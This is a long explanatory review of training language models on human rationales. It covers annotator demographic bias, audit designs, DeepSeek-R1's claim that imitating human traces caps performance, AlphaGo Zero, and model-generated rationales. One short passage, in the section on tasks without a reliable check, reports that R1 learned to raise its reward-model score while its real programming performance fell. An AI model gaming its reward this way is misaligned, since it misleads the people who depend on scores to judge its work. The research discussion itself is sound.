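Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four small language models on the same dataset, with three runs each. Highlighting every word that any annotator had marked mostly helped more than highlighting only the words all of them had marked, which suggests that the disputed words contain useful information. Neither comparison tested whether the rule for merging highlights changes how a model treats different groups. Storing each annotator's highlights separately leaves the choice of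 rule open.

### Whose highlights models match

Jakobsen and her co-authors conducted the most direct study of whether models' explanations match some groups' reasons more than others'. They recruited six equal groups through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each group consisted of Black, Latino or white people who were either under 36 or over 37. The final data contain 7,458 annotations from 744 people, who each labelled about ten items and highlighted the words that supported their choice.

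The items came from two sentiment datasets, DynaSent (customer reviews) and SST-2 (short film reviews), and from CoS-E. One person from each group annotated each item. In most rationale datasets, annotators explain a label supplied in advance, but Jakobsen and colleagues let them choose their own because a supplied label might suit some groups' intuitions better than others'.

People who disagree about a label will mark different words, so the researchers compared highlights only for items on which all six groups had chosen the same label. This left 209 of the 480 customer reviews, 152 of the 263 film reviews and 161 of the 500 CoS-E questions. The groups still marked different words. White annotators' highlights were on average more similar to other people's, and young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar on the sentiment datasets.

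The researchers then trained 16 BERT-style language models to label the texts, and applied two attribution methods to each model. Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the output back through the network to the input words. On the sentiment datasets, models generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, and tended to match white annotators best. On SST-2, however, they matched young white annotators better than older white ones. On CoS-E, agreement hardly differed between the groups.

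With LRP, the average overlap between models and annotators was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. This difference is modest, and a developer could easily miss it, because a model that agreed with a group's labels didn't necessarily match its highlights. Larger models didn't narrow the gap. They were generally more accurate, but in most of the tests they matched human highlights less well.

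Jakobsen and colleagues trained the models on labels alone, so the uneven agreement must have come from a source other than rationales, such as the labels, the pretraining text or the attribution methods. The researchers expect models to be less reliable for the groups they match poorly, but didn't test this.

The design also makes it hard to separate group differences from individual ones. Each item had only one annotator from each group, so it's impossible to tell whether two young Black annotators would have agreed with each other more than with the others. The groups are also more clear-cut than in the population. The researchers excluded 185 of the original 929 participants, mostly for reporting an ethnicity that didn't match the platform's records. Many of them had registered as Latino but described themselves as white.

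The group a model most resembles can also depend on the dataset, so a developer can't assume that a pattern found on one dataset will hold on another. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models' labels, though not their reasons, with those of annotators from different regions. With profiles based on the dataset the annotators had labelled, the closest group varied from model to model, but with profiles from three other datasets, models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

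### Whether training passes the bias on

The direct test would be to train the same model on each of two groups' rationales and see whether its behaviour differs. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. One obstacle is that few datasets contain both disagreement and separate rationales, as *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) points out.

The nearest substitute compares the groups posts are about, rather than the groups annotators belong to. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, trained RoBERTa on HateXplain and scored how well its explanations matched human highlights. They averaged the scores for posts about each of eight groups, including women, refugees and Jewish people, and subtracted the lowest average from the highest.

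The researchers also tried adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict which group a post is about from the classifier's internal state, while the classifier is trained to make that prediction harder.

| Training | Average match with highlights | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Labels and highlights | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Labels and adversarial debiasing | 0.56 | 0.036 |
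| All three | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Training on highlights improved the average match but barely narrowed the gap. Adversarial debiasing narrowed it much more. The figures need some caution because the paper is inconsistent in places. For example, RoBERTa trained on labels alone has an accuracy of 69.2% in one comparison and 74.8% in another. For BERT, the reported gap is 0.08, but the scores listed for its best and worst groups differ by 0.11. A change in the gap from 0.058 to 0.052 is too small to interpret without knowing how much the gap varies between training runs.

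Even an accurate measurement of this gap would provide little evidence of whether the model has taken over human biases. A model could match human highlights equally well for every group and still have copied the annotators' prejudices, because a model scores highly by matching the annotators.

### Evidence that rationales reduce bias

Mathew and colleagues report that training on human highlights made hate-speech classifiers less biased. They were concerned that classifiers would wrongly flag harmless posts that mention an often-abused community. They counted both hateful and offensive posts as toxic, then measured how often a model scored a random toxic post higher than a random normal one. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

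They calculated this for three selections of posts and trained two kinds of model, BERT and an older, smaller network. Each figure below combines the scores for ten communities and gives extra weight to the lowest.

| Posts compared | BERT, labels only | BERT, with highlights | Smaller network, labels only | Smaller network, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic and normal posts that both mention the community | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.653 | 0.691 |
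| Normal posts that mention it, toxic posts that don't | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.662 | 0.636 |
| Toxic posts that mention it, normal posts that don't | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.668 | 0.674 |

All three of BERT's bias scores improved with highlights, but one of the smaller network's fell from 0.662 to 0.636, although Mathew and colleagues write that highlights helped on all the bias measures. The score that fell reflects false alarms on harmless posts about a community, which were the original concern.

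It is also unclear why BERT improved. If it had learned to rely on the annotators' reasons, its explanations should have matched their highlights better, but they matched less well under both attribution methods used in the study. The researchers also didn't test random highlights, which have produced some of the same benefits as human ones in other experiments.

The highlights contain many names of communities. In hateful posts, the three content words that annotators highlighted most were two slurs and "moslems", and these words appear in 30% of the posts. In offensive posts, the top three were two insults and "white". Mathew and colleagues believe that including such words in the highlights helped to reduce bias. But *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu, 2022) reports better bias scores after hiding the names of communities from the model.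 Drawing attention to these words and hiding them both seem to help, so the cause of the improvement is still uncertain.

The most serious limitation is that these scores treat the majority label as correct. If annotators wrongly label friendly greetings in African-American English as offensive, a model that copies this mistake will score better than one that corrects it. The HateXplain result is therefore evidence that highlights can reduce some of a model's departures from its annotators' judgements, but it can't rule out that the model has taken over a bias in those judgements.

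### Whether rationales expose bias in the labels

Labels carry human bias too, so a developer can't avoid it by training on labels alone, but rationales can make some of it visible. If an annotator labels a friendly greeting "offensive" and highlights a dialect word in it, the highlight shows what the annotator objected to, which the label alone doesn't. A developer could then search for other posts with the same word highlighted and have speakers of the dialect check the labels on those posts.

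*InterFair* (2022) describes a system that applies this idea to a model's own explanations. When it predicts someone's profession from a short biography, it shows which words counted towards the prediction and which reveal the person's gender. Users can then tell the system in ordinary language to rely less on the words that reveal gender, and the prediction may change.

But rationales expose a bias only if it shows in their wording. If the rationales for admissions decisions hid a racial preference, someone could find it only by comparing decisions about similar applicants.

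A highlight can also reveal a protected attribute, such as gender, without naming it. In a toxicity detection test in *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (2022), a model given only the words selected as reasons for the toxicity label could predict gender almost as well as from the full text, with a score only 0.0032 lower. A model chose these words, but human highlights could leak information in the same way. Training a classifier to focus on the relevant words therefore doesn't guarantee that it will ignore gender.

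Better explanations don't automatically make a model fairer. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) compares five methods for improving fairness and three for extracting rationales, using biographies and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Improving either fairness or explainability did not improve the other.

Rationales can make annotators' biases visible, which is a good reason to collect and inspect them for a sample of the data. It is a weaker reason to train on them, since a developer can find and correct biased labels without teaching the model to imitate the annotators' reasons.

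### Keeping annotators' disagreement

A developer can train a model to predict what each annotator would say instead of merging their rationales. Sarumi and colleagues did this with VariErrNLI, a dataset of about 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Four annotators chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a sentence to justify each label. The system receives a code that identifies the annotator and some demographic details, then predicts that person's labels and writes an explanation in their style.

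The system predicted labels with an F1 of 93.9, compared with 70.5 for an earlier system without explanations. The source of this gain is unclear. The researchers kept the part that predicts labels fixed while they trained the part that writes explanations, so learning to explain can't have improved its label predictions. The system also imitated some annotators better than others. Its explanations scored 59.6 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to one annotator's explanations and 45.8 for another's.

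The model best imitated a German researcher aged 33, and the other three annotators were Chinese master's students in their twenties. With so few people, nobody can separate the effects of nationality, age and personal style. The experiment shows that a model can represent several points of view separately, but it doesn't measure bias.

Keeping every view also means keeping careless and prejudiced ones. To find mistakes in VariErrNLI, the four annotators later judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. A developer could similarly ask people from different groups to judge one another's rationales. An explanation that convinces only people from the group that wrote it should be examined more closely before anyone trains on it or discards it.

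Recruiting a varied group may not be enough to obtain varied rationales. Munir and colleagues recruited half of their annotators for direct experience of the topic they would judge, such as having migrated, yet a chatbot conversation about personal experience still changed the reasons that annotators gave.

Having that experience made no significant difference to how harmful people rated the posts. The conversation significantly raised the average rating, from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. It also lowered agreement between annotators from 0.111 to 0.066, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although annotator training usually aims to increase agreement.

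The conversation had the greatest effect on people the researchers had not recruited for their experience. In a sample of their rationales, the share that drew on the writer's own background rose from 10% to 48%. Often the researchers hadn't asked about that part of their background during recruitment. For example, some people judged posts about gender in light of their class or where they grew up. An audit that sorts annotators by a single recruitment question could miss such differences.

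The effect would probably be smaller with posts that were not chosen to divide readers. Participants may also have mentioned their background because they knew the study was about it, and the language model that ran the conversation could have introduced its own biases.

### Running an audit

Some checks need no extra annotation. Researchers can count repeated explanations and calculate how much of the data each annotator supplied. They can also leave all the work of some annotators out of training and test the model on it. If the model does much worse on those examples, it has probably learned the habits of the annotators it was trained on.

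To see whether groups notice different things, researchers can have at least two people from each relevant group label and highlight the same items. For items that everyone gave the same label, they can then compare the overlap of highlights within groups with the overlap between groups. If two older annotators have an average overlap of 0.60, as do two younger ones, but an older and a younger annotator have only 0.45, this suggests that the age groups notice different things. If all three figures are about 0.45, the differences are more likely to be individual. It also helps to check how many words each group marks, because a long highlight and a short one overlap less even when both annotators have the same reason in mind.

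The next step is to compare the model's important words with each group's highlights, before and after training on rationales. If training raises the overlap much more for one group, the model may have learned that group's reasons. This comparison needs an attribution method that was not used in training, since Ferreira and colleagues showed that a model can learn to match highlights under the method used in training while still relying on other words.

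One check is to train two copies of the model on the same texts and labels, one with group A's highlighted rationales and the other with group B's. Each version needs several runs with different random starting points, because even runs on identical data will disagree on some examples. If repeated runs with A's highlights differ on 3% of predictions, and models trained on A's and B's highlights differ on 4%, the choice of group has made little difference. If the A and B models instead differed on 9%, that would be much stronger evidence that the model has learned something specific to the group.

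The comparison should include a version trained on random words as a control. Where the two groups' models disagree, researchers should read the examples to find out whether the difference is a bias or a legitimate difference of opinion. A small trial is possible because Jakobsen and colleagues have published their annotations, including 480 customer reviews that all six groups highlighted.

**Changing a protected attribute.** Comparing groups of annotators can't reveal a bias that all of them share, but editing the input can. The edit changes only a protected attribute and leaves the correct answer the same, for instance by replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in "My Muslim neighbours are coming to dinner." Neither sentence is offensive, so a higher toxicity score for one of them is a sign of bias. If the scores for the same pairs differ more in a model trained with rationales than in one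 trained without them, the rationales have probably made the bias worse.

Swapping single words will miss bias that works through names, dialect or other clues. Testing for that bias takes fuller rewrites, checked by people who know the dialect or community, because a clumsy rewrite could change the meaning. Results should be reported separately for each group, since an overall score can hide a weaker result for one of them. In HateXplain, BERT trained with highlights scored about 0.8 overall at separating toxic from normal posts about the same community, but only about 0.7 for posts about Asian people.

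## Checking whether imitation limits what the model learns

A model that learns by copying human rationales may end up reasoning no better than the people who wrote them, even if the rationales are free of prejudice. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI makes this argument in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of training the model of that name. It says that human reasoning traces are hard to collect at scale and introduce cognitive biases, and that the performance of models trained on them is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars".

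The prices and biases described earlier give some support to the objections about scale and bias. The claim that imitation caps what a model can learn is less well supported. It holds for a model that copies people exactly, but there are ordinary ways to avoid the cap, and DeepSeek-AI's own experiment doesn't test the claim.

### Why imitation might cap performance

Developers usually use supervised fine-tuning to teach a language model to imitate people. Training on a question and a human-written solution raises the probability the model gives to each token of the solution. The loss is the sum of −log p over these tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each one.

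Over many solutions, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, mistakes included. Suppose 70% of the children in a class answer 56 to 7 × 8, and the other 30% answer 54. If we treat each answer as one token, a model that gives 56 a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61

A model that is better at arithmetic, and gives 56 a probability of 0.9, has an average loss of

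−0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.76

Training therefore penalises the better model for failing to predict the children's mistakes.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transcendence* for an idealised model with unlimited data. If every demonstrator contributes equally to every kind of question, the model learns the average of their behaviour, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best demonstrator's.

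### Choosing the likeliest answer

The proof assumes that the model picks its answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. A developer can instead have it give its most likely answer, usually by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always gives the most likely answer. Always giving the most likely answer would raise its accuracy on 7 × 8 from 70% to 100%.

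Imitation works less well when people make the same mistake. Suppose a model learns to answer 100 arithmetic questions from children who are right 70% of the time. On 90 of the questions, 76% of the children are right and the wrong answers vary widely. The other ten are sums like 36 + 59, where 80% of the children forget to carry the 1 and answer 85, and only 16% are right.

| | 90 questions with scattered errors | 10 questions with a shared error | All 100 |
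|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 76% | 16% | 70% |
| Model that samples its answers | 76% | 16% | 70% |
| Model that gives its likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The model that gives its most likely answer is much more accurate than the children because it doesn't make their scattered errors. But it never carries the 1, which was a common error among the children.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess. They trained small language models on records of games from the website Lichess, leaving out games by players rated above a certain limit. The records contained only moves and results, so the models had to learn the rules from those. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, to establish its rating.

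At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. In line with this, moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits.

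Lowering the temperature greatly improved the chance of winning in a few positions, but improved it only slightly in most. This fits the idea that a lower temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues call the effect denoising, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

The limit on what a model can learn by imitation depends on which mistakes the annotators share. Annotators who learned a task from the same manual will probably share more mistakes, which is a reason to recruit people with different training as well as different backgrounds.

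Reasoning traces need a slightly different method, because two traces rarely match word for word. Developers sample many traces for a question and take the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. This helps only if the right answer is the most common one. DeepSeek-AI tried it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. Voting over 64 attempts at each problem raised accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

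### Rewarding correct answers instead

An outcome reward can correct a shared error if the developer has the right answer to check against. DeepSeek-AI built DeepSeek-R1-Zero to see how much a model could learn from such rewards without human traces.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, putting the reasoning and the answer between separate pairs of markers. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the markers properly. It checked mathematics against a reference answer and ran code on test cases. The content of the reasoning didn't affect the reward.

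The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model that learned from the children makes four attempts at 36 + 59 and answers 95, 85, 85 and 85. Excluding the format reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

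| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 |
| 85 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| 85 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 85 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training makes the tokens in the attempt that reached 95 more likely and those in the other three less likely. A majority vote over these four attempts would have chosen 85, and imitation would have kept the right answer at 16%. With outcome rewards, a rare working method can gradually replace a common faulty one.

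If all four attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model has to reach the right answer by chance before training can make that answer more common. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The starting model therefore has to be fairly capable. In DeepSeek-AI's early trials, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters became repetitive as their answers grew longer, and did not improve meaningfully on AIME problems.

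Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Its traces also grew longer, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" appeared much more often after step 8,000, but the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about that point, which may have contributed to the increase.

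DeepSeek-AI puts the computing cost of training R1-Zero at $202,000, not counting the base model. The same money would buy about 15,500 clinical rationales at the $13 each that DeYoung and colleagues paid. Outcome rewards also need people to supply questions with reliable answers. But a reference answer is usually much cheaper than a worked solution, and trainers can use it to score thousands of the model's attempts.

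### The missing comparison

R1-Zero shows that a capable base model can learn to solve these problems without fine-tuning on human traces, but not that human traces would have held the model back. To test that, DeepSeek-AI would have had to train another copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base on human traces for the same questions, and *DeepSeek-R1* includes no such comparison. DeepSeek-AI writes in the abstract that its model surpasses counterparts trained on human demonstrations, but in the introduction it describes the idea that human reasoning patterns limit exploration as a hypothesis.

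The closest comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that the company built from the same base. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, about half of R1-Zero's 77.9%. But according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used an internal R1 model, rather than people, to generate V3's fine-tuning data for mathematics, programming competitions and logic puzzles.

DeepSeek-AI also applied outcome rewards to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from another developer. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. The researchers chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it came out before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, so its training text could not have contained traces from such models. This rules out the possibility that it copied its reasoning from those traces, but the experiment still doesn't compare outcome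 rewards with human traces.

Even R1-Zero learned from human reasoning before reinforcement learning began, and the "Zero" in its name refers only to the later training. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on web pages and e-books containing much mathematics and code. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that this exposed the base model to many reasoning traces, and that it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

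### AlphaGo Zero

Researchers at DeepMind ran a direct comparison for the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that researchers had long wanted to avoid relying on human knowledge because it can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues add that even reliable human data "may impose a ceiling" on performance.

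To test this, they trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of human experts. It played better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero at first, and it remained better at predicting human moves. But AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

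AlphaGo Zero also learned by a kind of imitation. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations and usually found a stronger move than the network's first guess. Training then taught the network to predict the moves that the search favoured, using the same kind of −log p loss that developers use to train models to imitate people. The improved network made later searches stronger. Imitation didn't cap the program's performance because the examples kept improving, whereas human examples stay the same throughout training.

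The expert-trained network learned only by imitation, so its defeat doesn't show whether human games would still handicap a program that later learned from its own games. A match against AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing this. Master used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human data and hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. The human games may have been a lasting handicap, although the hand-designed features could account for some of the difference.

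AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, then eventually played variations that were new to them more often. It was slow to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early. A program that had to give human reasons for its moves might have had trouble justifying the new variations. But Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so the program could play 4.9 million games in three days and score all of them correctly. Few of the tasks for which people write rationales have such exact rules or can be scored so reliably.

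### Comparing human and model traces directly

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared small language models fine-tuned on human-written solutions to mathematics and programming problems with ones fine-tuned on solutions from Gemma-2-27B, a larger model. They split Gemma's solutions into separate training sets by whether the final answer was right. They also had Gemma paraphrase the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details.

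The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

| Model and test | Human traces | Human traces, paraphrased | Model traces, right answers | Model traces, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, MATH | 17% | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemma 9B, MATH | 30% | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| Gemma 2B, MBPP | 22% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Llama 8B, MBPP | 40% | 45% | 49% | 43% |
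| Qwen 1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 46% | 47% | 45% |

Human traces came last in every row, behind even the model traces that all ended in wrong answers. On MATH, Gemma 2B scored 17% after training on human solutions, the same as it had scored before training when given four worked examples in its prompt.

This seems to support DeepSeek-AI, but the paraphrased traces suggest that much of the disadvantage of human traces comes from how people write rather than how they reason. The paraphrases were meant to keep the human method and change only the wording, and they closed at least half of the gap between human traces and correct model traces in every row. For Gemma 9B, they worked better than any other training set. Chandra and colleagues think that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Gemma 2B's loss at the start of training on MATH was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on correct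 model solutions, so the human wording was less familiar to it.

Despite the instructions, the paraphrases may also have filled in steps that the human writers left out. DeepSeek-AI similarly says that human solutions often omit the checking and reconsidering that a model would benefit from seeing. If so, asking people to write down their checks and false starts might help as much as replacing the human writers.

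Unfamiliar writing can also be a problem when it comes from another model. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model learned better from traces it had generated itself than from DeepSeek-R1's, although R1 was the stronger model.

The quality of the reasoning still matters. When Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma 2B entirely on deliberately nonsensical solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, its accuracy on MATH fell to 8%. The ordinary wrong-answer traces were much better reasoned than those solutions. The researchers read ten from the larger Gemma model and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten traces with right answers and found four fundamentally flawed. One of these four counted some choices twice when working out how many ways there were to choose four courses from six under certain conditions, yet still reached the correct total of 9.

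An outcome reward would give that solution full marks, so a model can learn to reach correct answers by steps that don't justify them. This matters to anyone who plans to show users the traces as explanations.

The models in this experiment are small, and each figure is the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, so all the figures are probably somewhat high. The experiment also can't reveal a cap on what models learn by imitation, because these models were still far below the level of their examples. The human solutions were correct, while every accuracy in the table is below 50%. The comparison measures how easily a model learns from human traces, and a model that learns slowly from them might still eventually surpass the people who wrote them.

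When the examples come from a strong enough model, imitation can work better than outcome rewards. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained with outcome rewards. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning on such outputs as a practical way to give smaller models strong reasoning ability without reinforcement learning.

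### The loss of readability

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Its training rewarded a muddled trace as much as a clear one if both led to the right answer. This is a serious drawback if the developer wants the model to explain its answers.

DeepSeek-AI reintroduced human style when it trained R1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style, a language model followed these examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the finished model, notes that the fine-tuning examples also came from other sources. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand of them, then trained it with outcome rewards, followed by further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

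| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after the human-style examples | After outcome rewards | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

The researchers had started again from the base model, which scored 15.6% on AIME. A few thousand examples raised that to 59.0%, most of the improvement that R1-Zero had needed thousands of training steps to achieve, so the score doesn't show that human style did great damage. DeepSeek-AI attributes the remaining shortfall to the small number of examples. The finished R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME but more than nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad. Human style may have caused some of that gap, but the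 two models' training differed in too many other ways to be sure.

To make R1's traces more readable, DeepSeek-AI discouraged mixing languages, among other measures, by adding a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. In a separate test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek-AI accepted the lower programming scores because people preferred the result.

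Making a reasoning trace more readable doesn't make it more faithful. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero because DeepSeek-AI found that users respond well to first-person reasoning. The company warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and says the vivid reasoning mainly reflects the company's own engineering.

### Tasks without a reliable check

The quality of outcome rewards depends on how accurately the outcome can be checked. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. Proofs written in a formal language avoid this problem, since a computer can check every step. Tasks such as creative writing have no comparable check, so for these the company used human annotation to create training examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

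It kept this stage short because the reward came from another model, trained to rate how helpful a response was. With longer training, R1's rewards kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. R1 had evidently learned ways to raise its reward without giving better answers.

For film reviews and hate speech, a program can easily check a model's label against the annotators' label, but that label is itself a human judgement. Rewarding the model for matching it removes the annotators' reasons from training but keeps their labels, including the biased ones. Outcome rewards can make a model more accurate than its annotators only when the correct answer comes from a source other than their judgement, such as a calculation, a test case or a record of what happened to a patient.

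### Testing for a cap

A developer who has trained a model on human rationales can check whether it performs any better than the annotators by testing both on the same questions. The correct answers must not depend on the annotators' opinions, because otherwise the model will lose marks wherever it is right and they are wrong. The annotators should not see the correct answers before giving their own.

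Suppose individual annotators average 70%, their majority vote gets 85%, and the model's most common answers also get 85%. The model has done better than a typical annotator, but probably only by averaging out the annotators' separate mistakes. A score of 92% would mean the model had learned something the majority vote doesn't capture.

Another check is to list the questions the model gets wrong in nearly every attempt and compare its answers with the annotators'. If the model and most of the annotators answer 85 to 36 + 59, the model has probably copied their failure to carry the 1. More rationales from the same people won't correct the error, but a reference answer or an annotator who carries correctly might.

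If the model falls short of the annotators, the cause may be the wording of their rationales. To test this, the developer can have a language model paraphrase the rationales, train a new copy on the paraphrases and compare it with the original model. Where answers can be checked automatically, it is also worth training one copy with outcome rewards alone and another on the human rationales first, then with the same outcome rewards. If both end up equally accurate, the human rationales have not lastingly reduced accuracy, and the developer can choose the copy whose reasoning is easier to read.

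## Using rationales written by models

Developers who can't afford to have annotators write rationales can generate them with software. The methods differ mainly in how much human input they still need. The earliest needed a human label for every text and a ready-made tool for finding opinions, while some recent ones need neither labels nor known answers.

### Automatic highlights

Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, repeated the film-review experiment of Zaidan and colleagues with automatically generated highlights. They assumed that a good highlight expresses an opinion that agrees with the review's label. One version used OpinionFinder, an existing program that picks out positive and negative phrases. If most of the opinion words in a sentence matched the label, the whole sentence became a highlight.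 Another version replaced the program with a list of about 8,000 words, and a third chose a quarter of the sentences at random.

| Highlights used in training | Overlap with human highlights (F-score) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.56% |
| Human | – | 91.61% |
| OpinionFinder | 49.5 | 91.78% |
| Word list | 52.6 | 91.39% |
| Random sentences | 27.3 | 90.00% |
| OpinionFinder and human together | – | 92.50% |

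The automatic highlights worked as well as the human ones, although the two overlapped only moderately. Random sentences gave almost half the gain, an early sign of the effect Herrewijnen and colleagues later found in neural networks.

A phrase that convinces a person can mislead a classifier that weighs each word separately. One annotator marked a passage that called a film "impossible to hate", where "impossible" and "hate" are both negative words. OpinionFinder did not mark it, which Yessenalina and colleagues consider an advantage.

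On reviews of books, DVDs and videos, automatic highlights raised accuracy by between one and three percentage points, and highlighting random sentences worked about as well as the other two methods. These reviews are short and consist mostly of opinions, so almost any sentence is relevant. On texts like these, a developer should try random sentences before paying for a better method.

### Explanations from a model trained on human ones

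OpinionFinder can mark sentences but can't write free-text explanations. A developer who needs them can fine-tune a language model on some human explanations and have it write the rest. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) tried this with T5, a 2019 language model, in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*. They used two sets of human explanations, CoS-E and ECQA, for the same questions about everyday knowledge. ECQA's annotators had to explain why each option was right or wrong.

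Crowdworkers compared the human explanations with T5's for 120 questions. They found useful background knowledge in about 63% of the human explanations from ECQA and 42% of those from the T5 model trained on them. For CoS-E, the figures were 46% and 38%. Other models that received T5's explanations with the test questions answered at most 47% correctly, compared with 57% for a model that used no explanations.

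Sun and colleagues also report that adding 5% of the human explanations to the training data improved performance by 47.22%. This is a relative gain, from 40.68% to 59.89%, on only 59 test questions, or about 11 more correct answers. The researchers chose those questions because their explanations gave background knowledge without giving away the answer, which was true of only 5% of the CoS-E explanations they examined. The 5% used for training was a random sample, so only the test explanations were selected for quality.

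Both models also received a human explanation with each test question. The baseline had not been trained on explanations, and adding them lowered its accuracy on the full test set from 57% to 46%. Without explanations at test time, the model trained on 5% of the explanations scored 53.8%, slightly below the baseline's 57%. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use a human explanation supplied with a question, but not that training on explanations improves its answers when none is supplied.

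Neither result is much evidence about current models. The four models from 2024 that Dhaini and colleagues tested already answered 79% of ECQA questions correctly without explanations, and human explanations didn't raise that figure. T5 also wrote poorly by today's standards, and even a model from 2021 could write explanations that crowdworkers judged better than those of the CoS-E annotators.

### Learning from answers that turn out right

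That model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used it to show that a model could produce its own training rationales from very few human examples. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions with five options each, the method works as follows:

1. Show the model ten questions with rationales, then have it write a rationale and an answer for each of 9,741 training questions.
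2. Keep the rationale if the answer is right.
3. If the answer is wrong, mark the right one in the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in the right answer, but delete the hint, so that the model seems to have found the answer unaided.
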